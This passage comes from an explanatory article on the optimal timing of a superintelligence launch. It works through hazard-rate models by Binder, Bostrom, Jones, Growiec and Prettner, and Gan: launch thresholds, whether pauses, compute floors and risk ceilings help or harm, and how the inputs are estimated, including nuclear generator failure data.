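| 8 years | 9.0% | 90.3% | 84.0% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% | 73.3% |
| 60 years | 0.05% | 94.1% | 54.9% |

Small errors in timing make little difference. With the lower background rate, launching after 20 or 40 years instead of 30 raises the total risk by less than one percentage point. A tenfold error in the background rate is much more serious. If people wait 30 years because they believe the rate is 0.1 percent, when it is really 1 percent, they face a higher total risk than if they had launched on the first day.

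The starting risk affects how long to wait but not the level of risk at which to launch. With a yearly background rate of 1 percent, someone who puts the starting risk at 90 percent should wait about 23 years instead of 8, but should still launch when the transition risk falls to 9 percent.

If safety research achieves nothing, b is zero and the threshold is 100 percent. The world should then launch at once, whatever the risk, because any constant hazard is eventually fatal and even a 1 percent chance of permanent safety is better than none.

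The background hazard also limits how long it is worth waiting, however fast the research is. Even if a delay of t years made the launch perfectly safe, the chance of surviving the delay at a yearly hazard rate h would be e^(-ht). Once that falls below the chance of success from launching today, the delay is not worthwhile. If that chance is 80 percent, the longest wait that could be worthwhile is about 22 years at a background rate of 1 percent and about 223 years at 0.1 percent.

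### When the rule gives the wrong answer

Binder warns that the rule is only a local test, because it compares launching now with launching slightly later. If it favours waiting, a short wait is better than launching now, but a much longer wait may be better than launching now even when the rule favours launching.

Suppose the transition risk is 20 percent and will stay there for five years, until a new method for checking AI systems cuts it to 2 percent. The background risk is 1 percent a year. Research won't lower the transition risk this year, so under the rule the world should launch now, with an 80 percent chance of success. Waiting for the new method raises that chance to 93 percent. Such cases can't arise if the transition risk declines steadily, but research often stalls and then jumps, so anyone using the rule to justify a launch has to look further ahead than next year.

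Binder also leaves out futures worse than extinction and treats all successful launches as equally good. If some successes are much better than others, people may have a reason to wait even after the risk of extinction has stopped falling.

### If some danger remains after success

The assumption that success ends all risk is easy to drop. Suppose a successful launch lowers the hazard rate from h to h₁ instead of to zero. The chance of surviving to some later date T is then:

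e^(-ht) × q(t) × e^(-h₁(T - t)) = e^(-h₁T) × q(t) × e^(-(h - h₁)t)

The factor e^(-h₁T) is the same whenever the launch happens, so it does not affect the best date. The rest is Binder's formula with h - h₁ in place of h, and the threshold becomes:

p* = (h - h₁)/(b + h - h₁)

Waiting adds only the part of the background hazard that the launch would remove. If the launch cuts the hazard from 1 percent a year to 0.2 percent rather than to zero, the transition risk at which launching becomes better than waiting falls from 9.1 to 7.4 percent, and the wait rises from 8 to 10 years.

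In the three-level worked example, the 10 percent transition lowers the hazard rate from 0.5 to 0.2 percent a year. If its risk fell by 10 percent a year while the world waited, the threshold would be 2.9 percent and the best wait about 12 years. Compared with going at once, this raises the chance of surviving to any date after the transition by about 4 percent of its value. (Over a horizon shorter than about 22 years, never making the transition would be safer still.)

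If h₁ is at least as high as h, the transition is never worth making, as in the earlier comparison with staying put. The option of waiting strengthens the case against it, because the transition gets a little safer each year, which is a reason to delay it again. People who expect superintelligent AI to bring permanent new dangers, and doubt that it would remove many old ones, can reject the launch even if they think it would probably succeed.

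### Actors who count their own survival

The threshold depends on whose danger h measures. Humanity can survive a war that destroys a government. Binder suggests that a government threatened by nuclear war might therefore put its own background risk near 1 percent a year even in fairly peaceful times, when humanity's extinction risk is 0.1 percent. It would be willing to launch at a risk of 9 percent, although the best threshold for humanity is 1 percent. If it launched after 8 years, humanity's chance of success would be about 90 percent instead of 96 percent.

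Binder therefore concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk, if it brings the transition risk below the government's threshold for launching but leaves it above humanity's. Suppose a new technique cuts the transition risk from 12 to 8 percent. The government now launches immediately, although humanity would do better to wait.

But in the model, the technique does no harm. Without it, the risk would have kept falling by 10 percent a year, and the same government would have launched in under three years, when the risk reached 9 percent. Publishing is harmful only if the delay would have changed who decides. For example, a treaty might have been signed in that time, or a more cautious project might have taken the lead. Someone who wants to keep a safety technique secret on these grounds needs a reason to expect such a change.

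Competition can raise an actor's threshold much further. In standard theory about irreversible investments, great uncertainty is a reason to delay, yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains this by modelling the race as a game in which each side wants to move first.

Binder's formula gives a rough idea of how strong this pressure could be. Suppose an actor puts the yearly hazard of a rival launching first at 10 percent, and considers that outcome as bad as extinction. Its total hazard from waiting rises from 0.1 percent to 10.1 percent a year, and its threshold rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent, so it would launch at once at a risk of 20 percent. If the rival reasons in the same way, each is right to fear the other, and both launch at a risk that would have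 made them wait if they had no rival.

### Counting individual deaths

About 170,000 people die every day. None of the calculations so far include these deaths as a loss, because humanity survives them. Bostrom asks when to launch if only the interests of people already alive matter, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, the hazard rate while waiting is the ordinary death rate, which is far higher than any plausible rate of extinction from causes other than AI.

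The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. In general, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is then better than never launching if:

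x < 1 - (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life without improving its quality, the limit falls to 33 percent. So the 97 percent depends mostly on the assumption that AI will cure ageing.

#### The best date

The comparison between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting. If the risk falls at rate b, expected years of life from a launch at time t are:

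E(t) = (1 - e^(-m₀t))/m₀ + e^(-m₀t) × (1 - p₀e^(-bt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch and the second the years after it. Setting the slope to zero gives the best date:

t* = (1/b) × ln[p₀(m₀ + b)/(m₀ - m₁)]

If the logarithm is negative, the best launch date is now. Otherwise, it is when the risk falls to (m₀ - m₁)/(m₀ + b). This threshold is almost the same as the extended version of Binder's, with death rates in place of existential hazards. The denominator differs slightly because years of life before the launch now count as well.

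With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about eight months, and the risk at launch is still 18.6 percent. For nearly the same transition, Binder's rule gave a wait of 30 years and a risk of 1 percent when the background rate was 0.1 percent a year. The waits differ, despite almost identical safety progress, because a year of waiting lowers humanity's chances by 0.1 percent in Binder's model and takes about 2.5 percent of everyone's lives in the other.

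Adding more realistic preferences changes the eight-month wait, though not by much. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a wait of 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3 percent a year. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. If extra years lose some of their value as lives get longer, the wait is 1.1 years.

Faster safety progress can make the best wait longer or shorter. In the basic version, again with a starting risk of 20 percent, people should launch immediately if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, because waiting gains so little. They should wait 2.6 years if it falls by 50 percent a year, but only nine or ten months if it falls by 99 percent a year, because most of the risk is soon gone.

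Bostrom doubts that progress would be steady. Researchers can learn only so much from weaker systems, so he expects the fastest progress just after the first fully capable system exists, when they can study it before putting it into general use. In many resulting scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Binder's warning about local comparisons applies here, because slow progress beforehand is no evidence that a pause at the end would be wasted.

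The best launch date also differs between people. Under the same formula, someone who expects to live another 10 years should accept a launch at any risk below about 48 percent. Someone who expects another 60 years should wait about four years, until the risk has fallen to 13 percent. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, moves the best date earlier, because old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose from a launch and less time to wait.

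#### Objections

One published objection starts from a footnote in Bostrom's paper that allows the risk to be read as the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people, as long as the other 3 percent get their 1,400 years. Most people would consider the certain death of 97 percent monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the 97 percent chance of extinction is worse, since it will probably leave no one to have descendants. So if the certain deaths are unacceptable, the risk of extinction should be too.

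Bostrom's simple comparison shows only that life expectancy would rise if people accepted a 97 percent risk. He does not recommend accepting it, and he warns that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. A defender could also say that deliberately killing 97 percent of people is morally different from letting a risky technology go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

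These answers only partly address the objection, because large risks are also acceptable under the later models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the timing formula gives a launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. Waiting a few more decades would make the launch far safer for humanity, but most people alive today would die before it happened, and a person-affecting view gives no weight to the later generations who would be alive to see it.

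In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom replied to critics of the person-affecting view that he does not endorse it as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth analysing separately.

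If it is one part, the threshold can be worked out for the combination. Suppose someone values both the long lives that existing people could have and the survival of humanity after them. The cost of waiting is then the average of the two hazards, weighted by how much each matters. With equal weights, a death rate of 2.5 percent and an extinction rate of 0.1 percent average 1.3 percent, and Binder's formula gives a threshold of about 11.5 percent. If humanity's future matters nine times as much, the average is 0.34 percent and the threshold is about 3.3 percent. (These are the thresholds today. They fall as people now alive die, because the long-term future then makes up more of what is left to protect.)

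### Trading extinction risk for economic growth

Taking the risk could bring faster economic growth as well as longer life. In a 2024 model by Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

In a simple version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year at an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, and growth stops when the planner switches the AI off. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. The planner chooses when to switch off the AI to maximise the chance of surviving until then multiplied by the value of life at the level of consumption reached.

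If each doubling of consumption is worth the same as the last (γ = 1), the value of life rises from 6 to 6 + 0.1T after T years. The planner should stop when another year of growth would raise this value by only 1 percent, which happens when 0.1/(6 + 0.1T) = 0.01. The solution is T = 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last (γ = 2), the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4.4 percent.

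*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares a planner's tolerance for different forms of extinction risk. Without AI in charge of the economy, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no existential risk. With AI in charge, consumption grows by 30 percent a year, but people may go extinct. The planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year and has a γ of 1.5.

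| Form of the risk | When the planner would accept it |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a known date | Only if the date is at least 196 years away |
| A single risk when AI takes charge | Only if it is below 0.28 percent |
| A 0.003 percent risk at the start, then possible extinction after 50 years | Only if the chance of the later extinction is below 1.2 percent |
| A hazard rate that rises with the logarithm of consumption | Never |

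The planner tolerates delayed extinction more easily than immediate extinction, because people enjoy the growth first and discounting shrinks the loss. A more patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk but requires certain extinction to be further away. With γ at 1, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1 percent raises the acceptable immediate risk from 45 to 69 percent and the minimum delay before certain extinction from 42 to 85 years. Patience makes the long future more valuable, which increases both the benefit of surviving the gamble and the loss from a fixed extinction date.

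Unlike Binder's threshold, the 0.28 percent limit applies to a planner who has to choose now between accepting the risk and giving up AI for good. A planner who could wait might refuse a risk below 0.28 percent today because it would be lower next year.

The limit is also very sensitive to γ, falling from 45 percent if γ is 1 to about 0.001 percent if γ is 2. Growiec and Prettner, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, prefer values above 1 on empirical grounds, but add that no one knows whether estimates of individual attitudes to risk apply to human extinction.

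The acceptable risk depends almost as much on a less visible assumption about how far today's consumption is above subsistence, the level at which life has no value in the paper's model. The paper's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. When γ is 1.5, they already have 99.5 percent of the wellbeing that unlimited consumption could give them, so further growth would add almost nothing and hardly any risk is worth taking. If they consumed 100 times the subsistence level instead, the same equations would put the acceptable immediate risk at about 6 percent.

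None of these figures include the benefit of longer lives from AI. When Jones lets AI reduce mortality, the planner accepts a much higher total extinction risk. Extra consumption is worth little to people who are already rich, but they would still value not dying. This is the main reason Bostrom's limit can be 97 percent when the limit in *The Economics of p(doom)* is 0.28 percent.

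## What happens when the model is given numbers for an AI takeoff?

In four papers released in October and November 2026, Li Gan made the fullest attempt to put numbers into a model of this kind. The papers cover the takeoff period, in which capability F rises from 0 (AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks).

### The equations

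A company at the frontier of AI divides its computing power among paying customers, capability research and safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan makes the speed of progress depend on the computing power that goes to capability research:

v = φ(F) × √(x × K)

Here K is the company's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of research with a model of capability F. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period, because better models are better at AI research. Because of the square root, four times the computing power gives twice the speed. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a constant share gives twice the speed a year later, even without any rise in φ.

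Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by:

σ × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)]

The safety share s is normally 5 percent of computing power, and σ is the knowledge that a month of research adds at that share. Half of this knowledge comes from studying the models the company already runs, which needs no dedicated computing power. Extra computing power therefore adds only a limited amount of safety. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would raise the share twentyfold but learn only 2.74 times as fast.

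The hazard rate combines these pieces:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(-S)

The bracket holds the state hazard and the transition hazard from the accounting identity. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion, and adding 0.693 to S halves them. In the basic version, knowledge never goes out of date, so a month of research makes every later month safer.

### Where the inputs come from

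Three of the main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. They come from a worked example it wrote for a proposal on regulating American AI companies. Gan chose most of the other inputs and describes the result as a scenario that shows what those judgments imply.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
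| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk if the government caps each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Split between state and transition hazard | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Hazard in the upper half of the capability scale | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
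| Shares for capability research, safety and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Gan's assumption |
| Knowledge from a month of safety research (σ) | 0.0861 | Gan's fit to the 40% |

There is a little evidence for the growth of computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but he calls this a fast case. No comparable evidence supports the split between state and transition hazard, because no one has observed either hazard.

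The assumption about the upper half of the scale matters more than it may seem because progress accelerates. A company at full speed needs about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three months for the rest, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and a month at that final rate would carry a risk of about 70 percent.

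### Fitting the effect of safety research

The most important number is σ, which determines how much safety the company gains from extra time. Gan obtains it by treating the 40 percent judgment as the result of a pause in which the company stops capability research for the first 12 months but continues its usual safety research. Its computing power also stays constant during the pause, and afterwards it follows exactly the path it would have followed without the pause.

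The 75 percent risk at full speed is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk is one of 0.511. While the company waits, it faces only the state hazard of its first model, which is 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge accumulates. The fit requires:

0.00235 × (1 - e^(-12σ))/σ + 1.386 × e^(-12σ) = 0.511

The first term is the hazard during the pause, and the second is the hazard of the whole takeoff after a year of extra learning. The solution is σ = 0.0861. With this value, a year of research multiplies all later hazard by e^(-1.033), or 0.356, which cuts it from 1.386 to 0.493. The hazard during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

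This value of σ means that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all remaining hazard. That is a strong claim, and it depends on modeling the 40 percent scenario as a pause. The AI Futures Project described a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. Such a regime could also reduce risk by keeping a dangerous model off the market. If that accounted for part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, a month of research would remove less hazard than Gan's figure.

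### The value of a month

Suppose the company stops for a short time at some point in the takeoff and then resumes the same path. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, w the hazard rate while it stands still, and m the safety knowledge it gains per month. A month's research removes roughly a fraction m of the hazard ahead, and the month of waiting adds w. The hazard saved per month of delay is therefore:

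value of a month = m × A - w

At the start, m × A is 0.0861 × 1.386, or 0.119, and w is 0.002, so a month of delay reduces the hazard by 0.117. A 12-month pause reduces it by less than twelve times this, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next month to remove. The multiplier is (1 - e^(-12m))/m, or 7.48, and 7.48 × 0.117 is 0.875, the fall from 1.386 to 0.511.

The formula compares the same two things as Binder's rule, but here the danger of waiting comes from the AI the company is already running, and that danger rises as the AI gets stronger.

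| Month in which the company stops | Hazard still ahead | Gain from a month of research | Cost of a month of waiting | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | -0.126 |

The value of a month of delay falls slowly for a year, then quickly, and turns negative at month 15.9. About two thirds of the original hazard still lies ahead at that point, so research still has plenty left to reduce. But the company's current model is now so dangerous that another month of exposure to it adds more risk than a month of research removes. The company still faces a risk of about 60 percent, which an ordinary month of delay no longer reduces.

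How the company uses its computing power during the pause only slightly changes when further delay stops being worthwhile. If it shifts the computing power from capability research to safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and the value of a month of delay starts at 0.255 and stays positive until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and delay stops being worthwhile at month 14.8.

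### When safety research teaches nothing

These benefits of delay all depend on learning. To isolate the effect of time alone, Gan sets the productivity of safety research to almost zero and rescales the hazard so that the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. He then tries several rules that would slow a company down.

Under compute floors, the government reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. In Gan's version, this leaves 7.7 percent for capability research instead of 50 percent. The takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. The risk rises by 5.4 percentage points, as the accounting identity predicts.

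A lag on research models does more harm, raising the risk by 16.8 points. Under this rule, the company may use only models at least 21 months old for its own AI research. The rule slows research most when the frontier has recently moved fastest, which is near the end of the takeoff, so it adds time at the most dangerous levels.

A 12-month pause at the start, however, lowers the risk by 4.7 points, although nobody learns anything during it.

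#### Why a useless year helps

In this test, computing power keeps growing during the pause, whereas in the earlier fit Gan held it fixed to measure the effect of learning alone. After a year, the company has four times as much computing power as when the pause began, so it starts the takeoff at twice the original speed. The takeoff then lasts 11.2 months instead of 18, so the year's pause delays its end by only 5.2 months.

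The pause adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028, to the cumulative hazard. But the company then spends about 30 percent less time near the halfway level and 26 percent less at the top, which removes 0.201 of state hazard. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the risk from 75 to about 70.3 percent.

The company now spends less time at the dangerous levels and more at the safest one. This lowers the risk only because state hazard is higher for strong models than for weak ones. If state hazard were the same at every level, the pause would raise the risk by making the takeoff longer. The date of the pause matters for the same reason. A 12-month pause lowers the risk if it starts before month 12.8, but raises it by 7.7 points if it starts in month 15.

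The benefit of the pause also depends on setting ζ to 1, which makes transition hazard exactly proportional to speed, so the faster climb does not change the total. If ζ is 2 instead, with the same total hazard at full speed, moving through the upper half of the scale 35 to 42 percent faster than without the pause adds about 0.29 of transition hazard. This is more than the pause saves, and the risk rises to about 77.7 percent. The pause stops helping once ζ reaches about 1.6.

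Gan notes that the AI Futures Project worries about an overhang, in which computing power that companies leave unused during an international agreement causes a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. In his model, that fast takeoff is the source of the benefit. Someone who thinks haste makes each step more dangerous therefore has reason to question the assumption behind the 4.7-point result. The calculation also assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the same rate during a pause, though they might well buy fewer.

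### Changing the hazard assumptions

In his paper on allocating computing power, Gan rebuilds the hazard functions under different assumptions about the state share, the concentration of hazard late in the takeoff, the result of the 12-month pause and the total risk, refitting σ each time. The table applies the formulas above to his cases. The last column is again based on the assumptions that safety research yields no knowledge and that computing power keeps growing.

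| Assumption | Value of a month at the start | Value turns negative | Effect of a 12-month pause at the start, without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.117 | Month 15.9 | -4.7 points |
| State hazard is 25% of the total | 0.116 | Month 16.6 | -2.3 points |
| State hazard is 75% of the total | 0.118 | Month 15.3 | -7.4 points |
| Half the hazard in the upper half of the scale | 0.122 | Month 15.1 | -3.1 points |
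| 90% of the hazard in the upper half | 0.116 | Month 16.4 | -5.1 points |
| The 12-month pause gives 50% risk instead of 40% | 0.081 | Month 15.3 | -4.7 points |
| The 12-month pause gives 30% risk | 0.160 | Month 16.2 | -4.7 points |
| Total risk is 25% instead of 75% | 0.024 | Month 15.9 | -2.7 points |

In every row, an early month of delay is worth having and a late one is not, and the turning point moves by less than a month in either direction. The state share, which looks like the most arbitrary input, hardly matters when safety research works, because learning reduces both kinds of hazard. It matters a good deal when research produces no learning, because speed then affects only the state hazard, and a pause would have no effect if that hazard were zero.

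Changing the total risk multiplies every hazard by the same factor, so the dates stay the same and only the size of the risk changes. Someone who thinks 75 percent is far too high can therefore still accept the timing results. If the total risk is 25 percent, the pause that Gan used for the fit cuts it to 10 percent, which is the same proportional cut in cumulative hazard as in the 75 percent case.

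Gan also repeats the main calculations for a takeoff that lasts 36 months. If nothing is learned from research, the compute floors add 1.7 points of risk, the lag adds 14.5, and the early pause removes 2.3. These effects are smaller than before but have the same signs.

### Which rules change from helpful to harmful?

Gan's other tests compare whole rules under different assumptions about safety research and about danger after the takeoff. He sets each rule so that it delays no level of capability by more than 12 months, and he keeps the risk of proceeding at full speed at 75 percent in every test. One rule, the risk ceiling, caps the hazard rate. When the rate would otherwise exceed the cap, the company slows down just enough to stay under it and moves the freed computing power into safety research.

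| Assumption | Compute floors | Pause with extra safety research | Risk ceiling | Lag on research models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | -58.6 | -54.8 | -10.5 | -6.8 |
| Safety research half as productive | -34.7 | -35.0 | +20.8 | +6.4 |
| Half of safety knowledge fades | -47.2 | -41.9 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| A quarter of the hazard comes after the takeoff | -60.3 | -54.3 | -19.8 | -12.4 |
| State hazard continues after the takeoff | -64.3 | -55.5 | -52.3 | -29.8 |

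The entries give the change in risk in percentage points. The compute floors and the pause lower the risk in every row, although the floors would raise it if research added nothing to safety knowledge. Both build up that knowledge early, when the models are still weak. The ceiling and the lag lower the risk much less reliably.

A cap on monthly risk can raise total risk. The cap has no effect until the hazard rate is high, which happens in month 13.1 in the baseline, so most of the delay comes when the company already has a dangerous model. If research is weak, the company also has to wait longer for enough knowledge to continue. It can stay under the cap every month and still accumulate more hazard because there are more months.

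Whether the ceiling raises or lowers the risk also depends on what Gan holds constant. If he halves the productivity of research and leaves the hazard functions alone, the risk at full speed rises to 93.5 percent, and the baseline ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. If he also rescales the hazard so that the risk at full speed stays at 75 percent, the same ceiling raises it to 81.6 percent. The rescaled version suits someone who is confident about the 75 percent but unsure why it is so high, while the unscaled version suits someone who is confident about how dangerous the models are and unsure only about the productivity of research.

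### Knowledge that fades

Safety research on one AI system may be of little use for its successors. A method for detecting deception in today's models might fail on a model that reasons differently. Gan therefore tries a version in which safety knowledge loses half its value as capability rises from 0 to 1. What the company learns at a capability of 0.5 keeps about 71 percent of its value by the end.

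Fading makes a pause less effective and gives the company a slight reason to delay it. Gan tests a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research computing power to safety, then follows its original path a year late. If all knowledge lasts, the best time to pause is at the beginning, which cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. With fading, the best time to start is month 2.1, and the risk falls only to about 31 percent. Waiting until then lowers the risk by just 0.03 percentage points compared with pausing immediately.

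Waiting has a further advantage if stronger AI makes safety research more productive. If productivity triples over the takeoff and knowledge does not fade, the best time to start the pause is still month 0. If productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best start moves to month 9.2, and the pause cuts the risk to 27 percent instead of 30. In this model, the common argument that safety work should wait for better AI therefore requires both rising productivity and fading knowledge, and even then waiting lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points. The argument is stronger in a slow takeoff. If the takeoff lasts 36 months, fading alone moves the best start to month 21.3, although this still lowers the risk by only about one point.

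Fading is worse for the paper's central plan. Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling of 0.0492 on the monthly hazard rate and a maximum delay of 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so the company needs safety knowledge of at least ln(57), or 4.05, by the end. If it used all its computing power for safety research, it would gain 0.236 a month and reach 4.05 in 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total. If research productivity is below 17.2/30, or 57 percent, of its fitted value, no rule can meet both limits.

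Developing the models also takes computing power, so a workable plan needs more than this minimum. In Gan's plan, the company spends 12 months on safety research alone, then follows the original schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can match the original pace with one eighth of it and use the rest for safety. The company keeps both promises if research productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value, and the risk is then 8 percent or less.

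If half the knowledge fades, the same plan needs 107 percent of the fitted value. Even a regulator who trusted the fit completely could not guarantee the result.

### Danger after the takeoff

In the baseline, all danger ends when the takeoff does. The justification is that an AI better than the top experts, if still under human control, can help people align its successors. The last two rows of the table of rules drop this assumption. In the more extreme of the two, the final model's state hazard continues after the takeoff, and at full speed more than four fifths of the hazard comes in that later period.

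The rules look better when the danger continues, mostly because late delay becomes more useful. The lag on research models cuts the risk by 29.8 points instead of 6.8, because the knowledge the company gains just before the end now also reduces the risk in the years that follow. The effect of each of the four rules keeps the same sign.

The danger in these versions is temporary, however. Safety research continues after the takeoff, and at the fitted productivity it halves the hazard rate about every eight months, so the total hazard is finite and the world soon becomes almost perfectly safe. Gan's tests therefore leave out the terminal rate, which matters so much in the very long run. A terminal rate of 0.2 percent a year would add only 0.02 of hazard in a decade, which is trivial compared with 1.386, but it would eventually add more than the entire takeoff.

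### Competitors, customers and other countries

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three competing companies into the same model, which so far has had only one. Each company counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because the rest of the loss falls on its rivals, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. The three companies complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a risk of 75 percent. If they could bind themselves to a common research share that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months, and the risk would be 6 percent.

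Gan chooses the pull of the prize to reproduce the 18 months, so that figure is an input and the 69 months is the result. The gap between racing and the common rule remains at a lower total risk, where the common rule cuts the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent. The fit is less robust, because no prize can make the companies choose the research share that Gan assumes if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or the total risk is below about 12 percent.

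A company can also do more safety research without slowing down. In the paper on allocating computing power, Gan considers a company that keeps its capability research at full speed and takes the extra computing power for safety from its customers. It puts more than a third of its computing power into safety at the start and returns to the usual 5 percent by the halfway level. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, but there is no delay. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the lower-risk case. Spreading the same loss evenly over the takeoff would reduce the 75 percent risk only to 58 percent, because earlier safety research protects more of what follows.

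Growing computing power, which made an early pause useful for a single company, is a problem for countries that agree to pause together. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. If the follower secretly broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After two years of accumulating computing power, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, so the two countries must spend more on monitoring each other. With the payoffs Gan assumes, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs to both countries for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if they also carry out matching safety research that each can verify.

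## Where do the numbers come from, and what if they are uncertain?

Engineers can measure both kinds of risk in the diesel generators that supply emergency power to nuclear reactors. When a reactor loses outside electricity, a generator has to start and then keep running. The risk that it fails to start arises once per emergency, like transition risk, while the risk that it fails after starting grows the longer it runs, like state risk.

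Ma (2025), in *System Study*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists both kinds of failure at American reactors for every year from 1998 to 2024. The totals are 301 failures in about 113,000 attempted starts, or 0.27 percent per start, and 272 failures in about 267,000 hours of running, or 0.10 percent per hour.

*Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023), an earlier study for the commission, gives the estimates that analysts use in risk models, with a range for each.

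| Failure | Estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to start | 0.22% per start | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Starts, but fails while taking up its load in the first hour | 0.33% per attempt | 0.11% to 0.66% |
| Fails after the first hour | 0.12% per hour | 0.04% to 0.23% |

The combined formula for survival applies directly. A generator's chance of getting through an eight-hour emergency is 0.9978 × 0.9967 × e^(-7 × 0.00118), or 98.6 percent, and its chance of getting through a 24-hour emergency is 96.8 percent. The hours after the first account for 60 percent of the total hazard over eight hours and 83 percent over 24 hours.

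Even these figures need checking. Most of the generator starts are tests, so Ma compares them with the occasions when a reactor needed its generators. The failures on those occasions were within the expected range. Rates also go out of date. Eide, Wierman and colleagues, who compiled the commission's baseline figures in 2007, cite evidence that reactor equipment had become more reliable since the 1980s and early 1990s.

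No record of existential catastrophes exists, and none ever will, because the first one would leave nobody able to compile it. Some of the models' inputs are based on data. Gan cites a finding that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and geologists and biologists can set upper bounds on natural extinction risk. But nobody has measured the hazard from advanced AI, or how much a month of safety research reduces it, so the numbers people give for these are judgments.

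### The AI Futures Project's example

Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk at full speed and the 40 percent risk under regulation from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. The group says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and gives its numbers only "for the sake of example". For the 40 percent figure, it assumes that the United States stays ahead of China. The group writes that, with three leading companies, a 40 percent risk means an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

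The arithmetic works if the takeoff still lasts 18 months. A 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.511, and dividing it among three companies and 18 months gives 0.95 percent per company per month. But the proposals are meant to slow the companies down, and the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. If regulation lengthened the takeoff by that whole year, to 30 months, a 40 percent total would allow only 0.57 percent. A regulator who let each company run a 1 percent risk every month for 30 months would be accepting a total risk of 59 percent.

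The AI Futures Project adds that the early months are probably safer than the late ones, so the limit for any single month would have to be higher than the average. It also compares its figure with the rule for American aircraft, which allows at most a 1 in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent monthly risk, spread evenly over the hours of the month, is about 14,000 times as high.

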